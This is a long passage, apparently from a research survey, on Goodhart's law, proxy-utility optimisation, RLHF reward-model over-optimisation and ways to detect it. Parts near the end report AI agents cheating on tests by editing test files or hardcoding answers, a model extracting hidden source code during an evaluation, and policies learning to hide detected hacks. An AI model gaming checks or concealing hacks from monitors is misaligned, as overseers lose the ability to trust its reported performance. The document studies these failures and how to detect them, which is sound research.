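One commenter suspected that the real world has too many variables for the calculation to be possible. Another pointed out that the model leaves out causal errors and changes in how the known variables behave under optimisation. Armstrong replied that an agent that expects such changes, and includes them in its utility function, will optimise more conservatively. He conceded that the model doesn't really deal with adversaries.

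### Which details have to be right

In 2021, Armstrong returned to the question in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* with three kinds of variable. Additive variables contribute to U in proportion to their size. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, must stay above zero or the additive ones are worth nothing. Disastrous variables, such as those that measure suffering, do enormous damage if they become very negative. If people care about some variables of each kind, then

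U = (sum of additive variables) × (1 if all necessary variables are positive, otherwise 0) − Σ e^(−v)

where the last sum covers the disastrous variables v.

The agent knows that n₁ of the N₁ candidate additive variables matter, as do n₂ of the N₂ necessary candidates and n₃ of the N₃ disastrous ones. It averages U over every possible selection, so each additive candidate counts for n₁/N₁ of its value. Letting one necessary candidate fall below zero multiplies the additive part by 1 − n₂/N₂. Each disastrous candidate subtracts (n₃/N₃) × e^(−v).

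Armstrong concludes that designers must list every variable and put it in the right category, but can be somewhat imprecise about how many variables in each category matter. Omitting a variable brings back the failure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe in their theorem. Putting a necessary variable in the wrong category can be just as bad, because the agent might sacrifice it for a gain elsewhere and so reduce the additive part of U to zero.

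Imprecise numbers are plausibly tolerable for disastrous variables, because the penalty grows exponentially. If ten of 100 candidates matter and one falls to −10, the expected penalty is about 2,200. Underestimating n₃ by a factor of ten reduces this to 220, but the penalty returns to 2,200 once the variable falls another 2.3 units.

Maximising the average is a less convincing solution for necessary variables. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and the agent has 20 opportunities to increase the additive total by 5%, each of which pushes a different candidate below zero. An agent that believes only one candidate matters expects to more than double U by taking all 20. If ten matter, the chance of sacrificing none of them is about 10%, and expected U falls to a quarter of its original value, even though the agent put every variable in the right category and was wrong only about n₂.

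### Is an average just another proxy?

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies to Armstrong's earlier arguments. His first objection is that an average of many imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. The average may withstand more optimisation than any single candidate, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

The algebra supports him. Suppose the candidates U₁, U₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Expected utility is linear, so maximising the average means maximising a single function

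V = Σ pᵢUᵢ

Now suppose that the true utility U is one of the candidates and has probability p. Let R be the average of the others, weighted by their probabilities. Then V = pU + (1 − p)R, and the proxy error is

W = U − V = (1 − p)(U − R)

Including U with a probability of 10% therefore removes only a tenth of the gap between U and the other candidates.

It does provide a limited guarantee, however. The V-optimal policy π* scores at least as well on V as the default π0, so any loss in U must be outweighed by a gain in R:

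loss in U ≤ (1 − p)/p × gain in R

People lose at most 1.5 times what the other candidates gain on average if p = 0.4, but they may lose 99 times that average gain if p = 0.01. So averaging protects people well when U has a high probability or the other candidates have little to gain, and poorly otherwise.

Demski's first-pass estimate is that the true utility, U, needs a probability above one half to guarantee that the agent's choice takes it into account. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first is U. One plan scores 0, 10 and 10 under them, and another scores 7, 5 and 5. The first plan averages 6.0 and the second 5.8, so the agent chooses the plan that is worth nothing to people, even though it considered U more likely than either alternative.

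The threshold of one half depends on every candidate having the same range of scores, such as 0 to 10. If the true utility has probability p, a plan worth 10 under it and 0 under the others averages 10p, while a plan worth 0 under it averages at most 10(1 − p). Without a common range, even a probability of 0.9 gives no protection, for the reasons Armstrong gave in his conditions on scale.

Demski adds that real cases should be less bad than this, because candidates are probable only if they fit the same evidence about people, so they should largely agree.

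### Steep losses

Armstrong answers that the threshold of one half applies only if U is roughly linear in resources. If losing something important makes U fall steeply, the agent will usually avoid the loss. In the three-candidate example, the first plan scores 0 under the true utility. The second plan would win if that score were anything below −0.5, and a score of −20 would bring the first plan's average down to −2.

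This works because a steep loss gives a candidate more influence than its probability alone would, but false candidates can have steep losses too. If the third candidate scored the second plan below −21, the agent would return to the first plan despite its score of −20 under the true utility. People therefore have to know roughly which losses are steep. Armstrong accepts this and says nobody can hope to defeat Goodhart's law without including such information. Demski agrees that extra information reduces the problem, but isn't sure it can remove it.

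Demski mentions another rule, which multiplies the candidates' scores after raising each score to the power of that candidate's probability. Under this rule, the first plan scores 0 and the second about 5.7. An agent using it never reduces one candidate's score to zero to raise the others.

He expects the rule to have problems, and one is that it depends on where each scale begins. Adding 10 to every score under the first candidate doesn't change which plan that candidate favours. But the first plan now scores 10 under the product rule and the second about 8.2, so the agent sacrifices the true utility again. Averages don't have this problem, because adding a constant to one candidate's scores raises every plan's average equally.

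### Missing candidates and poor calibration

The guarantee above assumes that U is among the candidates. Statisticians use the term *realisability* for the assumption that some hypothesis under consideration is true. Demski doubts it here because an agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, and its hypotheses will always be simpler than reality. People may not have an exact utility function, in which case there is no true candidate.

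Armstrong agrees that his approach requires realisability. He proposes to define human preferences as the output of a particular process for constructing them, so that the set contains the true utility function by definition. The set must then be enormous. Demski would prefer a method that still works when the set doesn't contain the true utility function, partly because a large enough set may be impractical.

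A commenter thought that realisability is a stronger condition than necessary, and that it would be enough for at least one candidate to veto each plan that people's real preferences would veto. But averaging doesn't give any candidate a veto. In the example with three candidates, the true utility is in the set and is still outweighed by the other two.

Demski's other requirement is calibration, which means that options with a given estimated value have that value on average. If options with estimates above 0.99 are usually worth about 0.5, a calibrated learner corrects those estimates, and the options it then ranks highest might have estimates of 0.989. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee such corrections unless the prior is right or realisability holds. For this reason Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the kind that comes from selecting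 on noise.

Calibration doesn't help much with extremal failures. A learner can correct its estimates only where it has seen enough results, and a strong optimiser may immediately choose options unlike any tried before.

*AISC team report* (2023) describes poor beliefs about values as a second-level Goodhart problem. A real agent has only an estimate of the ideal beliefs, so the average it maximises is itself a proxy. Adding beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are creates the same problem one level up.

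One of the project's simulations shows how much an agent's beliefs about proxy errors can matter. Its proxy errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. If true utilities lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an option with a proxy score of 0.4 is probably good, but one with a score of 0.6 is probably bad, because its true utility is likely to be about −0.4. Expected U rises and falls several times as the score increases. An agent that knows about the clusters can choose well, while one that assumes a single cluster around 0 would prefer the option scoring 0.6.

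### Can the agent ask instead?

Another reply to Demski was that an uncertain agent has a strong reason to ask people questions. If even one plausible candidate gives a plan very low utility, finding out whether that candidate is correct is valuable. Demski agreed that the agent would investigate. But asking questions uses resources, and some candidates may remain indistinguishable however many questions the agent asks. The agent will then optimise hard for the average of the remaining candidates.

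He expects maximising the average to favour unfamiliar plans. The remaining candidates all fit the same human feedback, so they give similar scores to plans like those people have already judged, but their scores for other plans differ more. There are also many more unfamiliar plans. Some will have extremely high scores under most of the candidates and terrible scores under the rest, and the high scores will outweigh the terrible ones in the average.

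The same commenter suggested a way to find the missing objections. Suppose someone looking after a pet alien has thought of an unusual way to please it. Before trying the idea, they could look for a hypothesis that fits everything they have seen but implies that the idea would kill the alien. This search generates candidate errors for a fixed-policy test. Each hypothesis still needs a probability because, as described earlier, someone who takes every such hypothesis seriously can never do anything new.

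Averaging may work better against causal failures. One commenter described an AI that treats endorphins as the whole of human happiness and fills the universe with drugged rats. If the agent also gives some weight to other measures of happiness, it has a reason to prefer whatever causes real happiness, because that should raise all the measures, while drugging rats raises only one. Demski objected that this isn't guaranteed. An agent that assigns equal probability to a paperclip utility and a staple utility will make just one of the two if an object that served as both would be too inefficient. The argument for averaging therefore depends on the measures having a common cause that the agent can produce efficiently enough.

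### Averages against worst cases

A more cautious agent could ignore the probabilities and use a worst-case rule, as Karwowski and colleagues did with their cone of rewards:

maximise over π the minimum over i of E(Uᵢ|π)

Under this rule, the agent would choose the second plan in the three-candidate example, because its lowest score is 5 and the first plan's is 0.

Armstrong thinks maximising the average is usually better than maximising the worst case, because the average uses information about trade-offs. He imagines 10²⁴ possible necessary variables, of which only one matters. A worst-case agent refuses to let any of them go negative, however much it could gain. If one is already negative, the agent treats the additive variables as worthless and would give up almost all of their value for a tiny chance of making that one variable positive again.

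He argues more generally that anyone who favours maximising the worst case must have a reason, such as a suspicion that the average ignores some terrible trade-off. They can then estimate how bad that problem would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, and include both in the average. He allows that people may be too clever in trying to write down all their preferences, so the cruder worst-case rule could be safer in practice. He also says he hasn't fully proved the argument.

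A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* offered a counterexample in which an opponent decides which variables matter. Someone has to drive across a minefield. The opponent had a limited number of mines, some of which may be duds, and placed them where they are most likely to do harm.

In a simple version with two routes, the opponent has one mine, which explodes 80% of the time if a vehicle drives over it. If the driver thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either route, each route has a 40% risk. Tossing a coin to choose also gives a 40% risk, so maximising the average gives no reason to do it. But an opponent who can predict the driver's choice will mine that route and raise the risk to 80%. The coin toss keeps the risk at 40% wherever the mine is, so it is the best choice under the worst-case rule if randomised choices are allowed.

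Armstrong's argument can partly accommodate this. A driver who knows that the opponent predicts fixed choices should let the probability of the mine being on each route depend on how the driver chooses. With those probabilities, expected utility also favours the coin toss. However, this requires the driver to model how the opponent responds, which is more than averaging over candidates whose probabilities are fixed in advance. Demski makes the related point that defeating adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomisation, which quantilisers already use.

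### Penalising uncertain estimates

A less drastic kind of caution is to reduce each option's estimated utility by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is. *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* defends this as a remedy for the optimiser's curse, which it calls the look-elsewhere effect, the term used in physics. For a choice among 40 options with independent, normally distributed errors, the post subtracts two standard deviations from every estimate, since about one of the 40 will be too high by at least that much.

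For 200,000 options, the post subtracts five standard deviations. This is slightly too much, since about two of 200,000 normally distributed errors exceed 4.4 standard deviations in either direction, and only about one search in nine would contain an error larger than five. The post also recommends counting only the options close enough to the top to win by mistake, and counting fewer still if their errors are correlated.

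The argument gives a role to Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for not knowing the probabilities themselves. A bet on a fair coin is risky, while a bet on a coin of unknown bias is also uncertain. If both bets have an average 50% chance of winning, the difference doesn't matter to somebody offered a single bet. But when someone picks the bet that looks best out of thousands, the uncertain ones are more likely to come top by mistake, as the noisiest actions did in Arbital's example.

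This is a sound reason to track how reliable each estimate is, but not to abandon Bayesian averaging, because the shrinkage formula described earlier already reduces noisier estimates more. The two corrections can also disagree. Suppose options have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. One option has an estimate of 10 with an error of standard deviation 1, and another has an estimate of 14 with an error of standard deviation 4. Subtracting two standard deviations of the error from each estimate gives 8 and 6, so the first option wins. Shrinking the estimates gives about 9.9 and 12.1, so the second wins, which is the better choice if the prior is right.

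Subtraction is useful when nobody trusts the prior, but neither method corrects an error that the agent doesn't know it might be making.

### Deriving the candidates from the proxy

All these methods start from a set of candidate utilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives such a set from the proxy V. It treats V as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environment the designer had in mind.

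In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths and avoiding grass. She never considers lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. Her proxy V gives lava no penalty, so a robot that maximises V may drive through it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If π_V is the robot's behaviour there when it pursues V, the probability that a designer with true utility U chooses V is proportional to

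exp(β × E(U|π_V))

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of U given V is then

P(U|V) ∝ P(U) × exp(β × E(U|π_V)) / Z(U)

where P(U) is the prior. Z(U) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that the designer could have chosen. This prevents a utility function from seeming likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high score.

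The training environment has no lava, so changing the value of lava in U doesn't affect E(U|π_V) or Z(U). The robot's beliefs about lava after seeing V are therefore the same as its prior, and the lack of a penalty in V is not evidence that lava is safe. The robot does learn a lot about grass and dirt from V.

### What to do with the candidates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject maximising the average because it discards the uncertainty that the inference preserved. Suppose crossing lava saves travel time worth 4 points, and lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. Its average value is 0, so a robot that maximises the average crosses it to save time.

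They use the worst case instead, under which crossing lava is worth −6, so the robot goes round. Armstrong's argument suggests another solution. If somebody knows that the bad surprises in unfamiliar terrain are larger than the good ones, the possible values might be −100, 0 and 10. The average is then −30, and the robot avoids lava without a special rule. This depends on the kind of knowledge Armstrong wants designers to include.

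Like the product rule, the worst-case rule depends on where each candidate's scale starts, so it needs a reference point. Suppose policy A scores 3 and 10 under two candidate utilities, and policy B scores 5 and 6. B wins because its lowest score is higher. If we add 10 to every score under the first candidate, A scores 13 and 10 and B scores 15 and 6, so A wins.

One solution is to measure each candidate from the same default:

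maximise over π the minimum over i of [E(Uᵢ|π) − E(Uᵢ|π0)]

This turns the fixed-policy test into a rule for choosing policies. The default always has a margin of zero, so the chosen policy does at least as well as the default under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried using the robot's initial state as the reference point, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. In their tests, the average features that the robot encountered in training worked best as the reference point. They think this was because the test maps usually contained a route much like those in training.

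They also compared taking the minimum once for a whole route with taking it separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more pessimistic, because the worst candidate can differ from step to step, but it was substantially more robust. The robot had a limited sample of candidates, and with separate minimums only one of them needs to give lava a low utility, whereas with a single minimum one candidate has to represent the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

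### How well inverse reward design worked

The method was tested on grid maps that were 5% lava, after training on maps with none, by counting how often the robot entered lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. It also handled a version of reward hacking in which two sensors had always agreed in training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both recognised.

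In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's proxy was a linear function of those numbers. When she used a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

These experiments show that the inference can preserve uncertainty about something the designer forgot. They are less informative about real designers, because the researchers generated the proxies themselves and ran no studies with people. The researchers also modelled designers' mistakes as independent, although people may keep overlooking the same thing.

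The method also makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, so the robot will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously with candidate utilities, including considering the worst case and comparing with a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the candidates to decide what to ask the designer will matter more.

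Inverse reward design also depends on realisability. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that there is a prior over true rewards and that the robot can approximately update it. The prior can cover a very wide set of rewards, but that set may still not include U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue values and considers only rewards that are linear in them. Probably none of those rewards would match what Alice wants, so the robot could not infer what she wants from her proxy.

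## Do perturbation tests catch over-optimisation in trained models?

In RLHF, V is the reward model fitted to people's judgements. The language model that developers train to score well on V approximates π*.

A tester can perturb the reward model, the answers it scores, or the data used to train it. To check whether any of these tests works, the tester needs some access to U. Asking people about every answer is too expensive, so most experiments use a stronger reward model instead.

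### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" reward model, which served as U, had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest V, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

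Under both methods, U rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the default policy, these curves fit the results:

gain in U from best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

gain in U from reinforcement learning = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

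The formulas also imply that the best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. If U peaks at n = 100, best-of-n does worse than the default only once n passes about 5 million.

With reinforcement learning, performance falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance d at which it peaks. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who trains for about three times as many steps as it takes to reach the peak could therefore lose everything training had gained. This extrapolates from fitted curves, but it suggests that harmful over-optimisation is much easier to reach by training than by sampling.

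In these experiments, a KL penalty made U level off sooner, as early stopping would, but didn't raise U at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but the KL divergence at which U peaked and the gap between V and U were almost the same for both. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable agent always finds more flaws in V, though they tested only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also cites a result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when trained with direct alignment methods, which use people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

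### More data and better judges

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest U that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

The peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while log M explained 99.0% and √M only 80.3%. The first two fits are too close to tell apart, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. On the √(log M) curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from there to 300,000. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. These experiments sampled and reweighted answers from a fixed language model, so they don't show what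 happens under reinforcement learning.

Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that successive rounds help less and less. It also reports that evaluators with better reasoning aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

### Editing the reward model and training again

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a re-optimisation test in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They started with six policies, each a 1.7-billion-parameter language model already trained against a proxy for 600 steps. The proxy scored these policies' answers about 0.7 standard deviations too high, judging by two stronger reward models. A typical answer contained about 16 headings or bold phrases and nearly as many list markers.

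The researchers made eight edited versions of the proxy, which raised or lowered the reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. A ninth version, the placebo, went through the same retraining with no intended change. They then trained each of the six policies for 200 steps against each of the nine versions, making 54 runs.

Before these runs, the researchers forecast the results from answers that the policies already gave. The forecast follows from the KL-penalised objective described earlier. The best policy for that objective multiplies the default probability of each answer by exp(V/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Adding a small W′ to V multiplies each probability by a further exp(W′/β). The expected amount of any feature f therefore changes by

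change in E(f|π) ≈ Cov(f, W′) / β

The covariance across answers to the same prompt is positive if answers with more of f tend to gain more from the edit. Early in training, the same covariance is multiplied by a factor that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps instead of β.

An edit therefore has the most effect on features that only some answers have. In this experiment, 39% of answers ended with a summary and 3% listed resources. Other things being equal, a small penalty should at first remove about eight times as many summaries as resource lists. If every answer ended with a summary, the same penalty would change nothing, because training would have no answers without a summary to favour.

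For 20 changes, the forecast predicted the same direction across all six starting policies, and all 20 predictions were correct. It explained 82% of the observed change in headings, list markers and length. A forecast based only on the weights of the listed features explained 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. Both percentages exclude two of the eight edits, which are the kind of runaway case a tester would most want to foresee. A rule fixed in advance excluded them because 48% and 30% of the answers they produced reached the length limit.

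When f is set to the overestimate V − U, the formula predicts over-optimisation. Over the first 30 steps, its predictions ranked the edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of these edits had reversed, although three real upgrades to the reward model kept their order.

Short trials can therefore be misleading. A 30-step trial of the artificial edits would have favoured the wrong ones. Yet Wang and colleagues note that a full run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams judge most edits on short runs or not at all. The covariance describes the current policy, and training changes that policy. When the researchers recalculated the covariance at a later checkpoint, the incentive left by some price cuts had grown or changed sign.

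Training also stopped well short of the theoretical optimum. The eventual response to an edit was about half what the 1/β formula predicts, so a tester who calculates π* from that formula will overestimate how far training goes.

### Ensembles as candidate sets

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Each member can be written as V + W′, so the ensemble is a small candidate set. Disagreement between members is a warning that at least some of them are wrong. Developers can train a policy on the members' average score, on their lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

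Aouad and colleagues write that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, citing early work by Thomas Coste and colleagues and by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues. Eisenstein's group concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Shared mistakes are one reason to expect that result. Suppose U and each model's error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps the answer with the highest average score out of 1,000. The table compares models whose errors are independent with models that share half of their error variance.

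| Models in the ensemble | U of chosen answer, independent errors | Overestimate, independent errors | U of chosen answer, half shared | Overestimate, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 0.59 | 2.56 | 1.54 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 0 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

A large enough ensemble finds the best answer and scores it correctly if its models' errors are independent. When the models share half their error variance, five of them achieve most of the benefit that an ensemble of any size could, and adding more never fully eliminates the overestimate.

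Disagreement between the members gives no warning in this example, because for errors like these the spread of their scores is statistically independent of their average. The members disagree about the chosen answer no more than about any other, even though together they overrate it by 1.54. Training on the lowest score would only add noise to the ranking.

Disagreement between models is useful when their separate errors are larger for some answers than for others. In Arbital's example, it would easily reveal the noisy actions, because independent estimates of them would differ by a hundred points or more. Reward models' scores may likewise differ more on answers unlike those they were trained on. But disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between models.

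Reward models are often trained from the same base model on the same set of comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reward models inherit value biases from pretraining and tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. If every member of an ensemble has these biases, they will all give a padded answer a high score. Adding another member from the same base model won't help much, but adding one with different pretraining and different data might.

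### Perturbing the answers

Another approach is to change the answer and see whether the score responds as it should. *Reward Auditor* (2025) argues that standard benchmarks don't do this, because they measure a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples similar to its training data. A model can pass them and still have weaknesses that appear only when its inputs are noisy.

A perturbation test can make a change that should lower the score. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that an automatic grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. If the score stays high, the grader isn't measuring quality.

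The perturbation can also be a change that should make little difference. Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 answers and left every other character alone. Removing headings and bold text lowered the proxy reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects. Either kind of formatting alone was enough to produce most of the increase in score, so a test that removed one at a time would greatly underestimate the effect of formatting.

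Scoring each answer after stripping out its formatting amounts to perturbing the utility function, because it defines a new function, V + W′, where −W′ is the score added by formatting. A fixed-policy test can then check whether the optimised policy still beats the default. Some formatting helps readers, so a fall in the score is evidence of over-optimisation only to the extent that the reward model rewards formatting more than people would.

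### How often do detectors get it right?

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report error rates for automatic detectors of reward hacking. They trained agents in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and three experts labelled 2,156 episodes as hacked or not. The experts agreed closely (kappa 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement). Judged against these labels, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes (recall).

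These figures come from six anomaly detectors, which flag things like sudden jumps in reward or unusual sequences of actions. None of them perturbs an evaluator, although a later version of this work has "Evaluator Stress Tests" in its title. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true one, so they can't run where U is unknown, which is where people most need a detector.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common hacking is. If a fifth of the labelled episodes were hacked, the reported figures imply that the detectors flagged about 5.6% of the episodes without hacking. If only 1% of episodes were hacked, the same detectors would raise about seven false alarms for every correct one.

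Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared a kind of perturbation test with other ways of detecting cheating. They gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. An agent could write a program that stored the answers to the visible tests, or edit the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with held-out tests, a language model judge and a check for edited files, and they verified all three against human review.

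Scoring a program on held-out tests keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the utility function, as a fixed-policy test does. The language-model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and adding held-out tests brought only a minimal improvement. One likely reason is that an honest program with a bug also fails held-out tests, so a failure doesn't show that the agent cheated, whereas the judge can read the program and see how it works.

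### One set of runs, three scores

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the same problem when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

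The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Every row uses the same runs. A score that changes more than twentyfold under a different but arguable rule is a poor guide to ability, and METR doesn't consider any of the three scores a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

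The comparison can't show whether a cheating attempt should count as a failure or a success, because that depends on whether the model could have done the task honestly, which may vary by task. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

All three rules also depend on METR noticing the cheating, and any cheating it missed counts as success in every row. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a policy penalised for a detected hack can learn to hide it, so a detector is more trustworthy when nobody trains against it.

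### Adding noise to measure inflation

Statisticians use a related test to estimate, without observing U, how much optimisation has inflated a score. They add random noise to V and optimise again. The optimiser exploits the new noise just as it exploited the noise already in V, so re-optimising makes random errors informative even if they average zero and would reveal nothing in a fixed-policy test.

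Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki (2018), in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, proved that this works under certain conditions. Let V = U + δ, where δ is a random estimation error that averages zero, and imagine scaling the error by a factor γ. By the envelope theorem from earlier, the best achievable score M(U + γδ) rises with γ at a rate equal to the expected δ of whichever policy is currently best. At γ = 1 that policy is π*, and

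E(δ|π*) = E(V|π*) − E(U|π*)

which is how much V overrates π*. On average, then, the inflation in the best score equals the rate at which the best score rises as the noise grows. Reducing the noise would take more data, but anyone can increase it:

1. Estimate V from the data, find π*, and record its score, M(V).
2. Estimate the standard deviation σ of the errors in V.
3. Choose a small number h, such as 0.1. Add normally distributed noise with variance ((1 + h)² − 1) × σ² to V, which makes the total error 1 + h times as large.
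4. Optimise again and record the new best score. Repeat this many times and take the average.
5. Divide the average rise by h, and subtract the result from M(V).

For step 3, the tester can instead re-estimate V from a random subset of the data. With h = 0.1, the subset contains about 83% of the original sample.

In the earlier example of ten worthless options, the highest estimate averages 1.54. Making the errors 10% larger raises this average by 0.154, to about 1.69. Dividing the rise by 0.1 gives an inflation of 1.54, and subtracting that from the original average leaves the correct value, 0.

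The method assumes that V is linear in the quantities estimated from the data, that those estimates are unbiased, and that there is almost always a single best policy. The set of policies must also be finite or suitably well behaved, and the errors must be close enough to a bell curve for the tester to imitate them. Increasing h makes the correction less erratic but more biased.

Ito and colleagues applied the method to the prices of 50 beers in a Tokyo supermarket. They fitted a model of demand to 35 months of sales, then searched for the most profitable prices for the following day. The actual gross profit had been 106,348 yen, and the model predicted 490,502 yen at the optimised prices, an increase of 361%. The corrected prediction was 124,477 yen, an increase of 17%. The lower figure is more plausible, but nobody tried the new prices to confirm it. In simulated investment portfolios,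 where the researchers knew the true values, the correction removed almost all of the overestimate on average.

The usual alternative is to choose a policy with part of the data and evaluate it with the rest. Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, show that this can work badly when data are scarce. In their example, 14 of 100 projects are worth 1 each and the other 86 are worth −1 each. The decision-maker has three noisy measurements of each project and picks every project whose measurements have a positive average.

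The chosen projects appear to be worth 18.36 in total, but their true value averages 2.97. Leaving out one measurement at a time and using it as a check gives an estimate of −1.86, so picking nothing would seem better. That estimate is about right for someone choosing with two measurements per project, but the decision-maker has three. Gupta and colleagues' correction, which also estimates how the best score responds to noise, gives 2.95.

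The answer is easy to check by hand here. Each project's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.82. Selection inflates the total by an average of 0.154 per project, or 15.39 over all 100 projects. Subtracting 15.39 from 18.36 leaves 2.97.

Their proofs cover problems with a linear objective and roughly normal errors. The correction becomes more accurate as the number of uncertain quantities grows, even if data on each remain scarce, provided that a small change in the data rarely changes much of the solution. In a case study of ambulance dispatch, based on cardiac arrests in Ontario, the correction did better than cross-validation. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) corrects the same bias without solving further optimisation problems, although linear problems must first be smoothed. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* extends the perturbation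 approach to cases where the uncertain quantities are estimated causal effects.

All these corrections deal with errors that would average out over repeated samples. A reward model's tendency to overrate long answers would not average out, because each version would probably have the same tendency if developers retrained the model on random subsets of the same comparisons. The noise test could estimate how much of the over-optimisation came from having too few comparisons, but it would miss whatever came from people's habits in comparing answers or from the base model's biases.
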